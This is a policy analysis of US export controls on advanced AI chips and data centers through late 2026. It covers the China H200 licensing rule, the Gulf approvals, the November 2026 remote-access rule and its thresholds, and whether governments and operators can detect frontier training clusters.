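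The new policy, published in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X falls just under the first limit, at about 20,900. Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed both. For chips within the limits, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review if the exporter makes a long series of certifications. Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify. An export to a Chinese company's data center in Shanghai can therefore get case-by-case review, while an export of the same chip to the company's data center in Frankfurt still faces a presumption of denial.

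Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what its maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The limit is measured by the amount of product shipped in the preamble and by total processing performance (TPP) in the regulation, but the result is the same for identical chips. If Nvidia had delivered 800,000 H200s to American customers since the product's launch, up to 400,000 could go to China. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.

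The limit protects American supply and keeps China's purchases of each product below America's. It does not restrict the size of any data center, so a Chinese company could put its whole share in one building. The permitted total rises with every chip sold in the United States.

Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' speed, memory and connections. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample from each shipment if it selects the sample itself. Testing prevents a seller from evading the performance limits by passing off a faster chip as an H200, but it cannot show how the chips will be used in China.

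Of the license conditions, those on renting the chips to remote users are closest to the earlier data-center programs. The buyer must describe how it screens customers and must keep military users and listed organizations from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended cloud customers from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.

| Subject | October 2024 program, outside D:5 | January 2026 rule, China and Macau |
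|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Description, with possible conditions in an approval letter | Description |
| Customers | List at application and every six months | List of intended cloud users from eight countries at application |
| Inspections | Signed agreement to on-site reviews | BIS may check the certifications by any method it chooses |
| Trained models | No general condition | A cloud provider may not pass trained weights to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees |
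| Quantity | No general limit | 50 percent of shipments to US customers |

A Chinese cloud company's list of intended users could be enormous, since nearly all of its customers are in China, and the list would be out of date within weeks. The rule does not require updates, though BIS could require them in an individual license. Checking the screening is harder still, because American officials need Beijing's permission to visit, and the rule does not require the buyer to agree to inspections in advance.

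Read literally, the condition on trained weights prevents a cloud provider from publishing a model trained on the chips unless BIS authorizes it, because publication gives the weights to everyone, including the Chinese military. This would affect Alibaba, which received one of the approvals described below, runs a large cloud business, and publishes the weights of many of its models. BIS would probably struggle to prove which chips had trained a particular model.

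BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year. It also gave certain applications that meet the new criteria case-by-case review under § 744.23, which contains the 2022 supercomputer control. But under that control, a large hall of H200s can still count as a supercomputer, so ordinary American processors and switches for the same installation could face a presumption of denial.

### Approved chips that mostly did not ship

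For China, license approvals were a poor guide to deliveries. In late February 2026, a Commerce official told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By May, Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, but none had been delivered. In July, Kessler told the committee that shipments had started but the number was "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

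The committee later published the license figures, reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). From December 2025 through May 2026, BIS approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million requested. Tencent's share was 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000 and Baidu's 43,000. The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). To ship them all within the 50 percent limit, the manufacturers would have had to supply about 1.76 million of the same products to American customers.

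If Tencent combined 150,000 H200s in one cluster, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 20 days at 40 percent of peak performance. Reuters has reported that several large Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, which would take nearly ten months to complete the same run at that rate. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, objected that more than 30 percent of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review. Commerce replied that the January rule imposes significant additional security requirements. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Law report that the Pentagon listed some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses.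 McGuire's criticism is still difficult to answer, because the rule bars military users but lets a company with alleged military ties qualify if BIS accepts its assurances about who will use the machines.

The U.S. government was to take up to 25 percent of the revenue from Nvidia's chip sales to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. This gives the United States a financial interest in approving sales that officials are supposed to judge on security grounds.

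### Drafts and bills

The administration tried at least once to return to general rules. In March 2026 Commerce put forward a tiered licensing structure for AI chips, then dropped it little more than a week later after the American AI industry objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. In August, the news outlet The Information reported on a narrower draft aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in countries such as Thailand and Singapore. Commerce planned to show the draft to trade groups as early as September. That effort led to the remote-access rule of November 2026.

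In January 2026 the House tried to address the same gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to control remote use of chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) compared this interest in regulating the cloud with the H200 decision and concluded that Washington was sending mixed signals about its aims. In August, Tom's Hardware still described Commerce's authority to issue a remote-access rule as uncertain.

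Another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would require licenses for certain AI chips and give Congress 30 days to block individual licenses by joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–2 in January, Roll Call (2026) reported, although it had a prominent opponent in the White House. In June the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, proposed a related amendment that excluded chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers. The Senate Armed Services Committee then added the OVERWATCH Act to its annual defense bill, according to Forkast. These were committee actions, and the administration still made the licensing decisions.

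### Individual terms or a published standard

The usual argument for negotiating is speed, and the record gives it some support. G42 and Humain got approvals six months after the president's visit, while the Data Center VEU program had approved no one in 19 months. But six months is not quick for two companies that had the White House's attention, and a smaller operator could expect to wait behind them.

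Negotiation also gives officials leverage that a general rule would not. They required one Emirati company to become American by a particular date, which no published standard would have done. But officials can use this leverage for many purposes, and the Gulf and China deals also involved a war, foreign investment and a share of Nvidia's revenue. Each added aim makes it easier for officials to accept weaker security in return for something else. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that some members of Congress have objected to the president's negotiation of export-control terms with China.

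The best argument for individual terms is that data centers differ in what they need to protect, and officials who know a building and its tenants could set better terms than a single standard would. Because Commerce has not published the terms, outsiders cannot check whether they did.

Unequal treatment is easier to see. In November 2025, G42 and Humain received the same approval on the same day. Eight months later G42 needed no license and Humain still did. The reasons BIS gave concerned the UAE as a country and did not compare the two companies' data centers. Anthropic is not on the list of American companies exempted in the UAE, although several of its competitors are. It can apply, but BIS describes the test only as a case-by-case assessment of US interests and the applicant's compliance record. The terms of the Gulf approvals are secret, so they are not much use as a precedent for the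 next applicant, although the Middle East Institute counts the regulatory precedent among their benefits.

Secrecy also limits oversight by Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks read the first H200 license in March 2026 and warned that it endangered national security, but disclosure rules kept them from explaining why. The public learned the number of approved chips at least five months after the approvals, and only because Mast used a special power under the export-control statute, a step he announced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

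BIS quickly abandoned both the 2024 program's terms and the AI Diffusion Rule, which weakens the argument that published rules provide continuity. G42's exemption of just under nine months is also very short for a company planning buildings and power plants. A published rule at least lets an operator see what has changed and what it must do next.

Officials can combine published conditions with case-by-case review, as the January 2026 rule does. As a result, the public knows more about what Tencent must promise to get American chips for a data center in China than about what G42 promised for one in Abu Dhabi. BIS could have taken the same approach in the Gulf by publishing minimum requirements for security, tenants and reporting, and setting stricter private terms for the largest sites.

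## The November 2026 rule on remote access to data centers

The US government published a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule eighteen months after promising one, and the new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It controls chips that remotely serve customers from China and other countries of concern. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

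The rule uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI". The two abbreviations mean the same thing in the rule. BIS took the new term from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*.

### Origins of the rule

When BIS announced the rule, it disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS staff must now answer exporters' questions about a text they did not write, and several of its terms need interpreting.

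The rule came out while Congress was asking how restricted Nvidia chips reach Chinese users. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had just left as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang soon returned, and *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that lawmakers were examining his return amid questions about restrictions involving Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company. But Commerce had been working on a draft about Chinese rentals in Southeast Asia since at least August, so the controversy probably explains the rule's timing better than its content.

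### What § 744.24 requires

The main provision is a new end-use control, § 744.24 of the EAR. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will be used in a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Officials review applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial in the 2022 supercomputer control.

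According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers chips under 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and computers under 4A090. It also covers products that BIS classifies elsewhere, such as encryption equipment, if they contain such chips, as well as related software and technology.

The usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply, so American-origin chips inside a foreign-made system remain covered whatever their share of its value. This probably matters little for a single AI server, since the chips account for most of its cost, but it could matter for a prefabricated data hall, which a manufacturer might sell with its cooling and power equipment.

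The control continues after delivery. Suppose a data center in Osaka receives 5,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later offers 2,000 of them to a developer in Shanghai. The data center then needs a license for the change of use, even if it bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export. BIS places this duty on the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer.

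The rule's most important departure from earlier end-use controls is that it gives the data-center operator a licensing duty of its own. The operator has the best information about its tenants because, unlike a chip seller, it signs their contracts and bills them. Exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau.

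Renting out computing power is still not an export. The license requirement applies to the chips and their use, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule narrows but does not completely overturn the position BIS took in its cloud opinions. Regulating the chips and their use is also legally safer, because BIS's authority over the movement and use of controlled hardware is well established. Commerce's authority over remote access as such was uncertain, and the House had passed a bill to provide it.

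The rule also leaves a large gap. BIS applies the control to data centers "wherever located", but a company that installs chips in Virginia does not export, reexport or transfer them within a foreign country. A developer in Hangzhou that rents 10,000 H100s in Virginia therefore seems to be in the same position as before the rule. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis published two weeks after the rule took effect, still gave data centers in the United States as an example of lawful access for Chinese companies.

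### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so an operator can provide up to 758 of them to the restricted customers without exceeding the threshold of 12 million.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips that fit within 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 574 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

That is a small installation by 2026 standards. The 758 H100s would fill 95 servers and draw about 530 kilowatts before cooling, while BIS's 2025 guidance recommended extra scrutiny only at 10 megawatts and above. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so three full racks would exceed the limit.

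The TPP threshold suits AI better than the one in the 2022 supercomputer rule, which counted double-precision arithmetic within a limited volume. TPP measures the arithmetic that AI developers use, and a chip designer cannot avoid the threshold by slowing the double-precision circuits. The threshold also applies regardless of the building's volume.

TPP measures capacity, however, not how much a customer uses over time. On its face, the rule treats a Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s for a weekend as a significant user, but not one that rents 700 for five years. In its first two months, the second company would receive about four times as many chip-days as the first would in a weekend.

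It is also unclear whether an operator must add together the computing power it provides to different Chinese customers. Suppose two unrelated companies in Beijing each rent 500 H100s in the same building. Each has 7.9 million TPP, for a total of 15.8 million. In the preamble, BIS refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which suggests counting each company separately. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as an aggregate for "companies", which suggests a combined count. The firm advises the industry to comment on how the aggregation works. A cautious operator would use the combined total until BIS clarifies this.

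### A tenant just below the threshold

Suppose the data center in Osaka rents 750 H100s to a developer in Hangzhou. The total is 11.87 million TPP, so § 744.24 does not require a license. Other controls still require one if, for example, the operator knows that the developer is training a model for military intelligence.

At 40 percent of peak speed, these chips would take the developer a little over four months to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 operations that DeepSeek used to train V3, and more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore prevents a frontier training run on one operator's machines, but it leaves the developer enough chips to train a useful model or to run a finished one for many users.

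If the developer asks for ten more H100s, the total rises to 12.03 million TPP and the operator needs a license. As BIS describes the control, it applies to any chip that will be used in a data center supplying the restricted customers above the threshold, even if those customers won't use that particular chip. Read literally, that description would require a license for every later shipment of advanced chips to the Osaka site, including chips for a Japanese hospital. A mid-sized operator could lose its license-free supply of advanced chips by serving one such tenant, so many operators would presumably turn the tenant down.

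The developer could instead rent 750 H100s from each of four unrelated companies. None of the four would exceed the threshold, and each might be unaware of the others. The developer would have 3,000 chips, although combining them for training would be difficult if the sites were far apart.

### Two linked sites

The rule also counts computing power across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing a tenant's chips between buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if a network, which can be purely digital, lets them operate as "a unified whole" by pooling resources, spreading work between them and copying each other's data.

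Suppose the Osaka company has a second site in Fukuoka and gives the Hangzhou developer access to 500 H100s at each. If the company's software treats the two sites as one pool and moves jobs between them, the developer has 15.8 million TPP and the company needs a license. The company doesn't need a license if the sites have separate networks and the developer must manage two accounts, because each site then counts separately, at 7.9 million TPP.

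Many real cases will fall between these two. Cloud companies commonly copy data from one site to another in case of fire or a power failure. A backup connection alone probably does not make two sites a unified whole, since they do not share work. The sites come much closer to being one if the operator can also shift customers between them when one gets busy. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted customers from the rest.

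The 2022 supercomputer control was weaker because BIS had said that computers connected over long distances through the internet did not count as one supercomputer. Under the new rule, digital links can count, but the rule is harder to apply when the tenant makes the link. If the Hangzhou developer rents from two unrelated companies and runs one training job across both, the sites may be working as a unit, although neither operator arranged it. Since each operator is liable only for what it knows, the developer could probably do this without either operator applying for a license.

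### A tenant whose parent moves

Suppose a London start-up rents 2,000 H100s in Osaka, with a combined TPP of 31.6 million. It has no Chinese parent, so § 744.24 does not apply. In March 2027, a company in Shenzhen buys the start-up. The start-up keeps the same office and staff and continues its training run.

The Osaka operator is now providing more than the threshold to a company whose ultimate parent is in a D:5 country. The rule applies even though the servers have not moved, because it covers a change from a permitted use to a restricted one after the original export. Once the operator knows about the acquisition, it appears to need a license to continue. It could instead reduce the start-up to 758 chips. BIS gave 90 days only to services that were already supplying restricted companies before the rule came out, so this operator could not rely on that period.

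Operators will therefore want contracts that require tenants to report a change of ownership and let the operator cut off their access. Without these terms, an operator could have to break either its contract or US export law.

BIS would find it harder to deal with a move in the other direction, in which a Beijing start-up transfers its head office to Singapore while its founders and most of its engineers stay where they are. If the start-up has no Chinese parent company, it may no longer meet the headquarters test. The operator must look into Chinese ownership and control, but individual Chinese founders who own the start-up do not by themselves count as a Chinese parent company. A recent move on paper should at least count as a warning sign.

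### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media user sees next. BIS said these do not pose the same national security threat. The exception benefits Chinese retailers and social media companies that serve foreign customers from nearby data centers.

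It also brings back the question of what a tenant is running on its chips, which the threshold otherwise avoids. An operator can easily count the chips but may not be able to tell how they are being used. A social media company with 5,000 H100s for video recommendations could use them at night to train a language model, and the operator might or might not notice a change in power use or network traffic.

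Mixed use is another difficulty. Suppose the same company openly uses 4,500 of the chips for recommendations and 500 for a chatbot. If the recommendation chips don't count, it has 7.9 million TPP and needs no license. If the exception covers only installations used entirely for recommendations, all 5,000 chips count and the total is 79 million. The first interpretation fits BIS's reasoning better, but it makes the operator's compliance depend on how the tenant divides its machines each day.

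### Services that were already running

The rule affects contracts that companies signed when rentals to Chinese customers were lawful. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described large cloud companies' investments of more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years. Carnegie said such arrangements were "perfectly legal", even inside the United States.

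A data center that was already supplying these customers above the threshold has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or it will "face future export restrictions". Decisions on ordinary license applications also have a nominal limit of 90 days, but several things can pause the count, so an operator that applied on the first day might still be waiting at the deadline.

A company that lacks a required export license is normally breaking the law and risks a penalty. Here, BIS instead threatens the operator's future supply of chips. One likely reason is that if the operator's existing chips arrived lawfully and the tenant has not changed, there is no new export or transfer for BIS to license. BIS can still refuse the operator's next order, which is a serious threat to a company that wants to keep expanding.

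Morrison Foerster reports that the rule also contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that these customers accessed remotely. An operator that rented to a Chinese developer in 2025 faces a deadline and might also be investigated for its past conduct.

BIS's cloud opinions strongly support treating ordinary rentals as lawful. BIS also calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing controls, which implies that those controls did not already cover the same activity. *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* reports that, earlier in 2026, BIS told bona fide data-center operators who otherwise complied with the EAR that they did not have to stop using or servicing installed chips.

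BIS would have a better argument about particular deals. If a Chinese company leased a whole building for seven years, chose the servers and controlled access to them, BIS could argue that the company had really received the chips and that the 2023 headquarters test applied. BIS could also act against an operator that knew the computing power would serve a weapons program, but neither argument would make every past rental a violation.

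### License requirements for five more countries

The second major part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees an unacceptable risk that they will end up elsewhere. A locally owned company in Kuala Lumpur generally needs a license for even a single H100, even if all its tenants are Malaysian hospitals.

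This country requirement covers a different problem from § 744.24, an end-use control meant for chips that stay in the data center and serve a Chinese tenant over the network. The requirement lets officials examine the buyer before it receives anything, which also helps against smuggling.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. According to Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, § 743.10 requires these reports monthly, with the first cycle starting on December 1. An American cloud company can therefore send 100,000 H100s to its own data center in Johor without a license, while a German company building a cloud data center next door needs one, even though Germany is a close ally.

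The exemption does not appear to cover § 744.24. If the American company rents 1,000 of its Johor chips to a developer in Shanghai, it needs a license just as its German neighbor would.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the American company would have had to keep less than 7 percent of its worldwide computing power in Malaysia and meet a published security standard. The new exemption depends on nationality and reporting. American ownership makes it easier for US officials to get records and impose penalties, but it does not make theft from a data center harder. Gayed welcomes the rule as deregulation and says openly that it favors American companies over foreign competitors.

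The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS lists possible consequences for governments that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, stricter chip licensing and a lower status in the export control system. It may also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List. Import restrictions could affect much more than chips, so the government of a Southeast Asian country that exports heavily to the United States has to take the threat seriously whether or not it wants more data centers.

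A smaller part of the rule concerns chip factories abroad, which must already presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips unless they can show otherwise. The rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is in a country where a license requirement applies. This makes it harder for a restricted company to design its own AI chip and have it made in a third country.

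### What remains of the AI Diffusion Rule and the Data Center VEU program

Since May 2025, companies had relied on BIS's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The November rule removes most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

| Provision | Status after November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| License requirement for advanced chips worldwide | Removed; the earlier requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 return, with five countries added |
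| Country allocations | Removed |
| License exceptions for allied buyers and small orders | Removed |
| Control on the weights of advanced models, 4E091 | Removed |
| Worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips | Kept |
| License exception for advanced chip manufacturing | Kept |
| Data Center VEU authorization | Unsettled |

As a result, a locally owned buyer in Warsaw or Zurich can again generally buy H100s without a license and no longer has to rely on an official's promise. The end-use control still applies to the buyer's tenants. American developers also no longer have to plan for the special license requirement for model weights.

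Whether the Data Center VEU program survives depends on the amended § 748.15, and the available accounts of that section conflict. Gayed writes in one passage that BIS removed the program's framework from § 748.15, but in others that it removed the program's caps. Operators could still apply for standing approval if BIS removed only the caps, but would have to rely on ordinary licenses if it removed the framework.

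The 2024 program did not automatically return when BIS rescinded the 2025 rule. In January 2025, BIS had replaced the program's terms with the UVEU and NVEU authorizations, and repealing an amendment restores the earlier text only if the repealing rule reinstates it. The older VEU program for factories does not depend on the data-center provisions, so removing them would not necessarily affect it.

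Whether the program still exists makes little immediate difference, because BIS had approved no data center by May 2026 and so probably no operator had an approval to lose. It matters more over a longer period, particularly in the five newly restricted countries. A locally owned Malaysian company that had no reason to apply in 2024 would now have a very good reason to do so if the program still exists.

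### Reactions and first effects

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule an important step in keeping chips out of the wrong hands in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster warned clients of major implications for many industries and suggested that companies raise their concerns with the agencies or in comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

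A week before the rule, SemiAnalysis argued that some restrictions on China were necessary but that poorly designed ones would damage American interests. It now expects Chinese developers to train models at home and run them in data centers abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The threshold does not distinguish between training and running models, but running them is easier to divide among small installations.

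Companies reacted within two weeks, according to Nanos and colleagues. They cite the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz for a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks paused loans for related projects, and data-center operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their Nvidia chips.

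These reports suggest that suppliers are being more cautious than the rule requires, at least if the halts include servers for exempt American buyers. Under a separate rule, companies have until December 21 to complete shipments that were already on the way, if they meet certain conditions. The resale reports also point to a problem for operators that want to leave the business. A company in Malaysia now needs a license to sell its chips to a Malaysian company, so its easiest customers are American companies, which can presumably bargain for a low price.

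AIAIAI.FYI reports that companies have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, an estimate it attributes to SemiAnalysis. The figure is a poor measure of how much business the rule will end permanently, because it combines delays with cancellations and operators still have until February to apply for licenses.

SemiAnalysis also estimates, in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have physically reached China. The estimate is based on the firm's own model of chip production and destinations. At 700 watts each, that would be about two million H100s, or considerably fewer if the 1.5 gigawatts also covers cooling and the rest of the servers.

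Three weeks later, Nanos and colleagues supported the claim with public trade data. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China, mainly because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it first ships the product. A server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia appears in China's figures as Taiwanese. This explains the gap without any smuggling, since the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

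The prices of servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia are better evidence. Their average value was $350,000 to $450,000, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI systems cost that much. They estimate the value visible in trade statistics at about $11 billion in 2026. The data make a large flow of AI servers to China likely, but they do not identify the chips, and the 1.5-gigawatt total depends on the firm's private model. If the estimate is roughly right, the license requirement for the five countries may matter more than the end-use control for remote customers in § 744.24, which does little about servers that have already left for China.

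## Whether controls on data centers decide where frontier models are trained

US export rules now control chips, buildings and tenants. For these controls to decide where companies train the most advanced AI models, five things have to be true:

- Frontier training needs large clusters.
- Governments can find those clusters.
- Operators can tell who is training what.
- The required security keeps thieves away from the chips and the model weights.
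- The United States controls enough of the chip supply for its terms to bind.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the premises about cluster size and chip supply fairly well, but it gives much weaker support to the premises about tenants and security. Rules for data centers, unlike rules for chips, depend on these weaker premises.

### How large a training cluster has to be

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, is the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations in the records of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computing. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A run of that size would need about 146,000 H100s for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak speed. Newer models may have used more, but developers rarely publish the figure.

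According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center in August 2024 was a Google site with the computing capacity of 80,000 H100s, and the largest site's capacity has since doubled every seven months. By November 2026 the largest site by power was New Carlisle, which Epoch lists under Anthropic and Amazon. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average.

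But the size of a single training run is an imperfect guide to how good the model is. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, although xAI had trained it on more data than any earlier model. Developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments to test training methods. Each experiment is much smaller than the final run, so a limit on individual runs hardly affects these experiments. A fixed limit also becomes outdated quickly. On the trend Epoch AI describes, about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

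The chips used to train a model may not have to be in one place. Google's DiLoCo method divides them into groups, and each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their parameter changes. Combining changes every 100 steps instead of after every step cuts the data sent between groups to about a hundredth.

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), went further and let the groups train without waiting for one another. A central program collects changes from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the combined result one piece at a time. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average, sixteen loosely connected groups spent 86 percent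 of their time on useful work, compared with 40 percent for one tightly connected cluster. But the team's real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips, so the finding about model quality still needs confirmation at frontier scale.

The connections can be slow. Developers trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet and synchronized it only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Synchronizing a model with 400 billion parameters at that interval would mean sending 800 gigabytes each time, or about 0.35 gigabytes per second. That is well below the limit of 1 gigabyte per second that BIS suggested in 2023 to prevent large training runs. But INTELLECT-1 was a much smaller model, and long gaps between updates might harm a large one more.

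Some companies already train models across multiple data centers. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) called xAI's Colossus 1 the largest single working cluster, but treated Google separately, calling it the "master of multi-datacenter-training".

Frontier training still requires an enormous number of chips, but it depends less and less on housing them in one building. This weakens limits on individual sites much more than limits on a customer's total. A developer who wanted 146,000 H100s in lots small enough to stay below the November 2026 threshold would have to rent from about 193 operators, which is hardly practical. A run a hundredth of that size would require only two operators.

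### Finding the buildings

Very large data centers are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers find them through news reports, building permits and satellite images, and recognize them by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. They then count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much power the computers use. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure.

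The method works even where the owner publishes little, as with Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch concluded that one of its buildings was running by May 12, 2026, because the structure was complete, the fans showed the colored blur of moving blades, and cars were parked in front.

Epoch AI's coverage began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which had about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. By December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46 percent, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Much of what it misses is probably in sites below 100 megawatts. Information about China is especially thin, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds. A government with spy satellites and informants can presumably track more computing power than Epoch, a nonprofit that buys its images.

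*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit for reliably detecting a data center by its visible signs at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that size, a fairly small building needs cooling towers normally found on a much bigger one. A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of chillers that hospitals and supermarkets have, and 100 fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one test in which a program that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a small sample on which to base a limit.

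Ten thousand H100s would need almost ten months to perform 10^26 operations, so the sites that matter most for frontier training are mostly large enough to be visible. However, Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, partly because about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced may have no traceable owner.

Officials already know about most operators under the US rules, because these operators applied for a license or bought from a supplier that reports its sales. Overhead imagery can't show who uses a data center. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, and says that such arrangements are often secret. A large site isn't necessarily used for frontier work either, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably goes to other things. A tenant at the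 November 2026 threshold may occupy only a few rows of racks in a much larger hall, and officials can learn about it only from the operator, the tenant or an informant.

### What operators can tell about their tenants

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a March 2024 paper, examines whether cloud companies could act as intermediaries for regulators, much as banks do when they check customers and report suspicious payments. It rates some checks as much easier than others.

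| What the operator would check | Feasibility | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Likely feasible for large customers | Customers can falsify much of the information |
| How much computing power the customer uses | Feasible | Few for large jobs, since billing records are very hard for customers to alter |
| Whether the customer is training or running a model | Likely feasible for large jobs | Customers can change how a job looks, probably at some cost in speed |
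| What code or data the customer uses | Not possible without access to confidential material | New technology might let customers prove some facts without revealing the rest |

The November 2026 rule mostly relies on the two easiest rows because it is based on how many chips an operator provides and to whom, though its exception for recommender systems is harder to police. The training ban in the AI Diffusion Rule also depended on the operator recognizing a large training run. BIS's 2025 policy on models for weapons and military intelligence depends on a purpose that might not be clear even from the code.

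*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether training can be recognized without looking at the customer's data. The researchers recorded nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference (running a finished model) and unrelated work on nine kinds of chip. A program that learned from these recordings told training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. When the researchers disguised the training, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases that the program had not seen.

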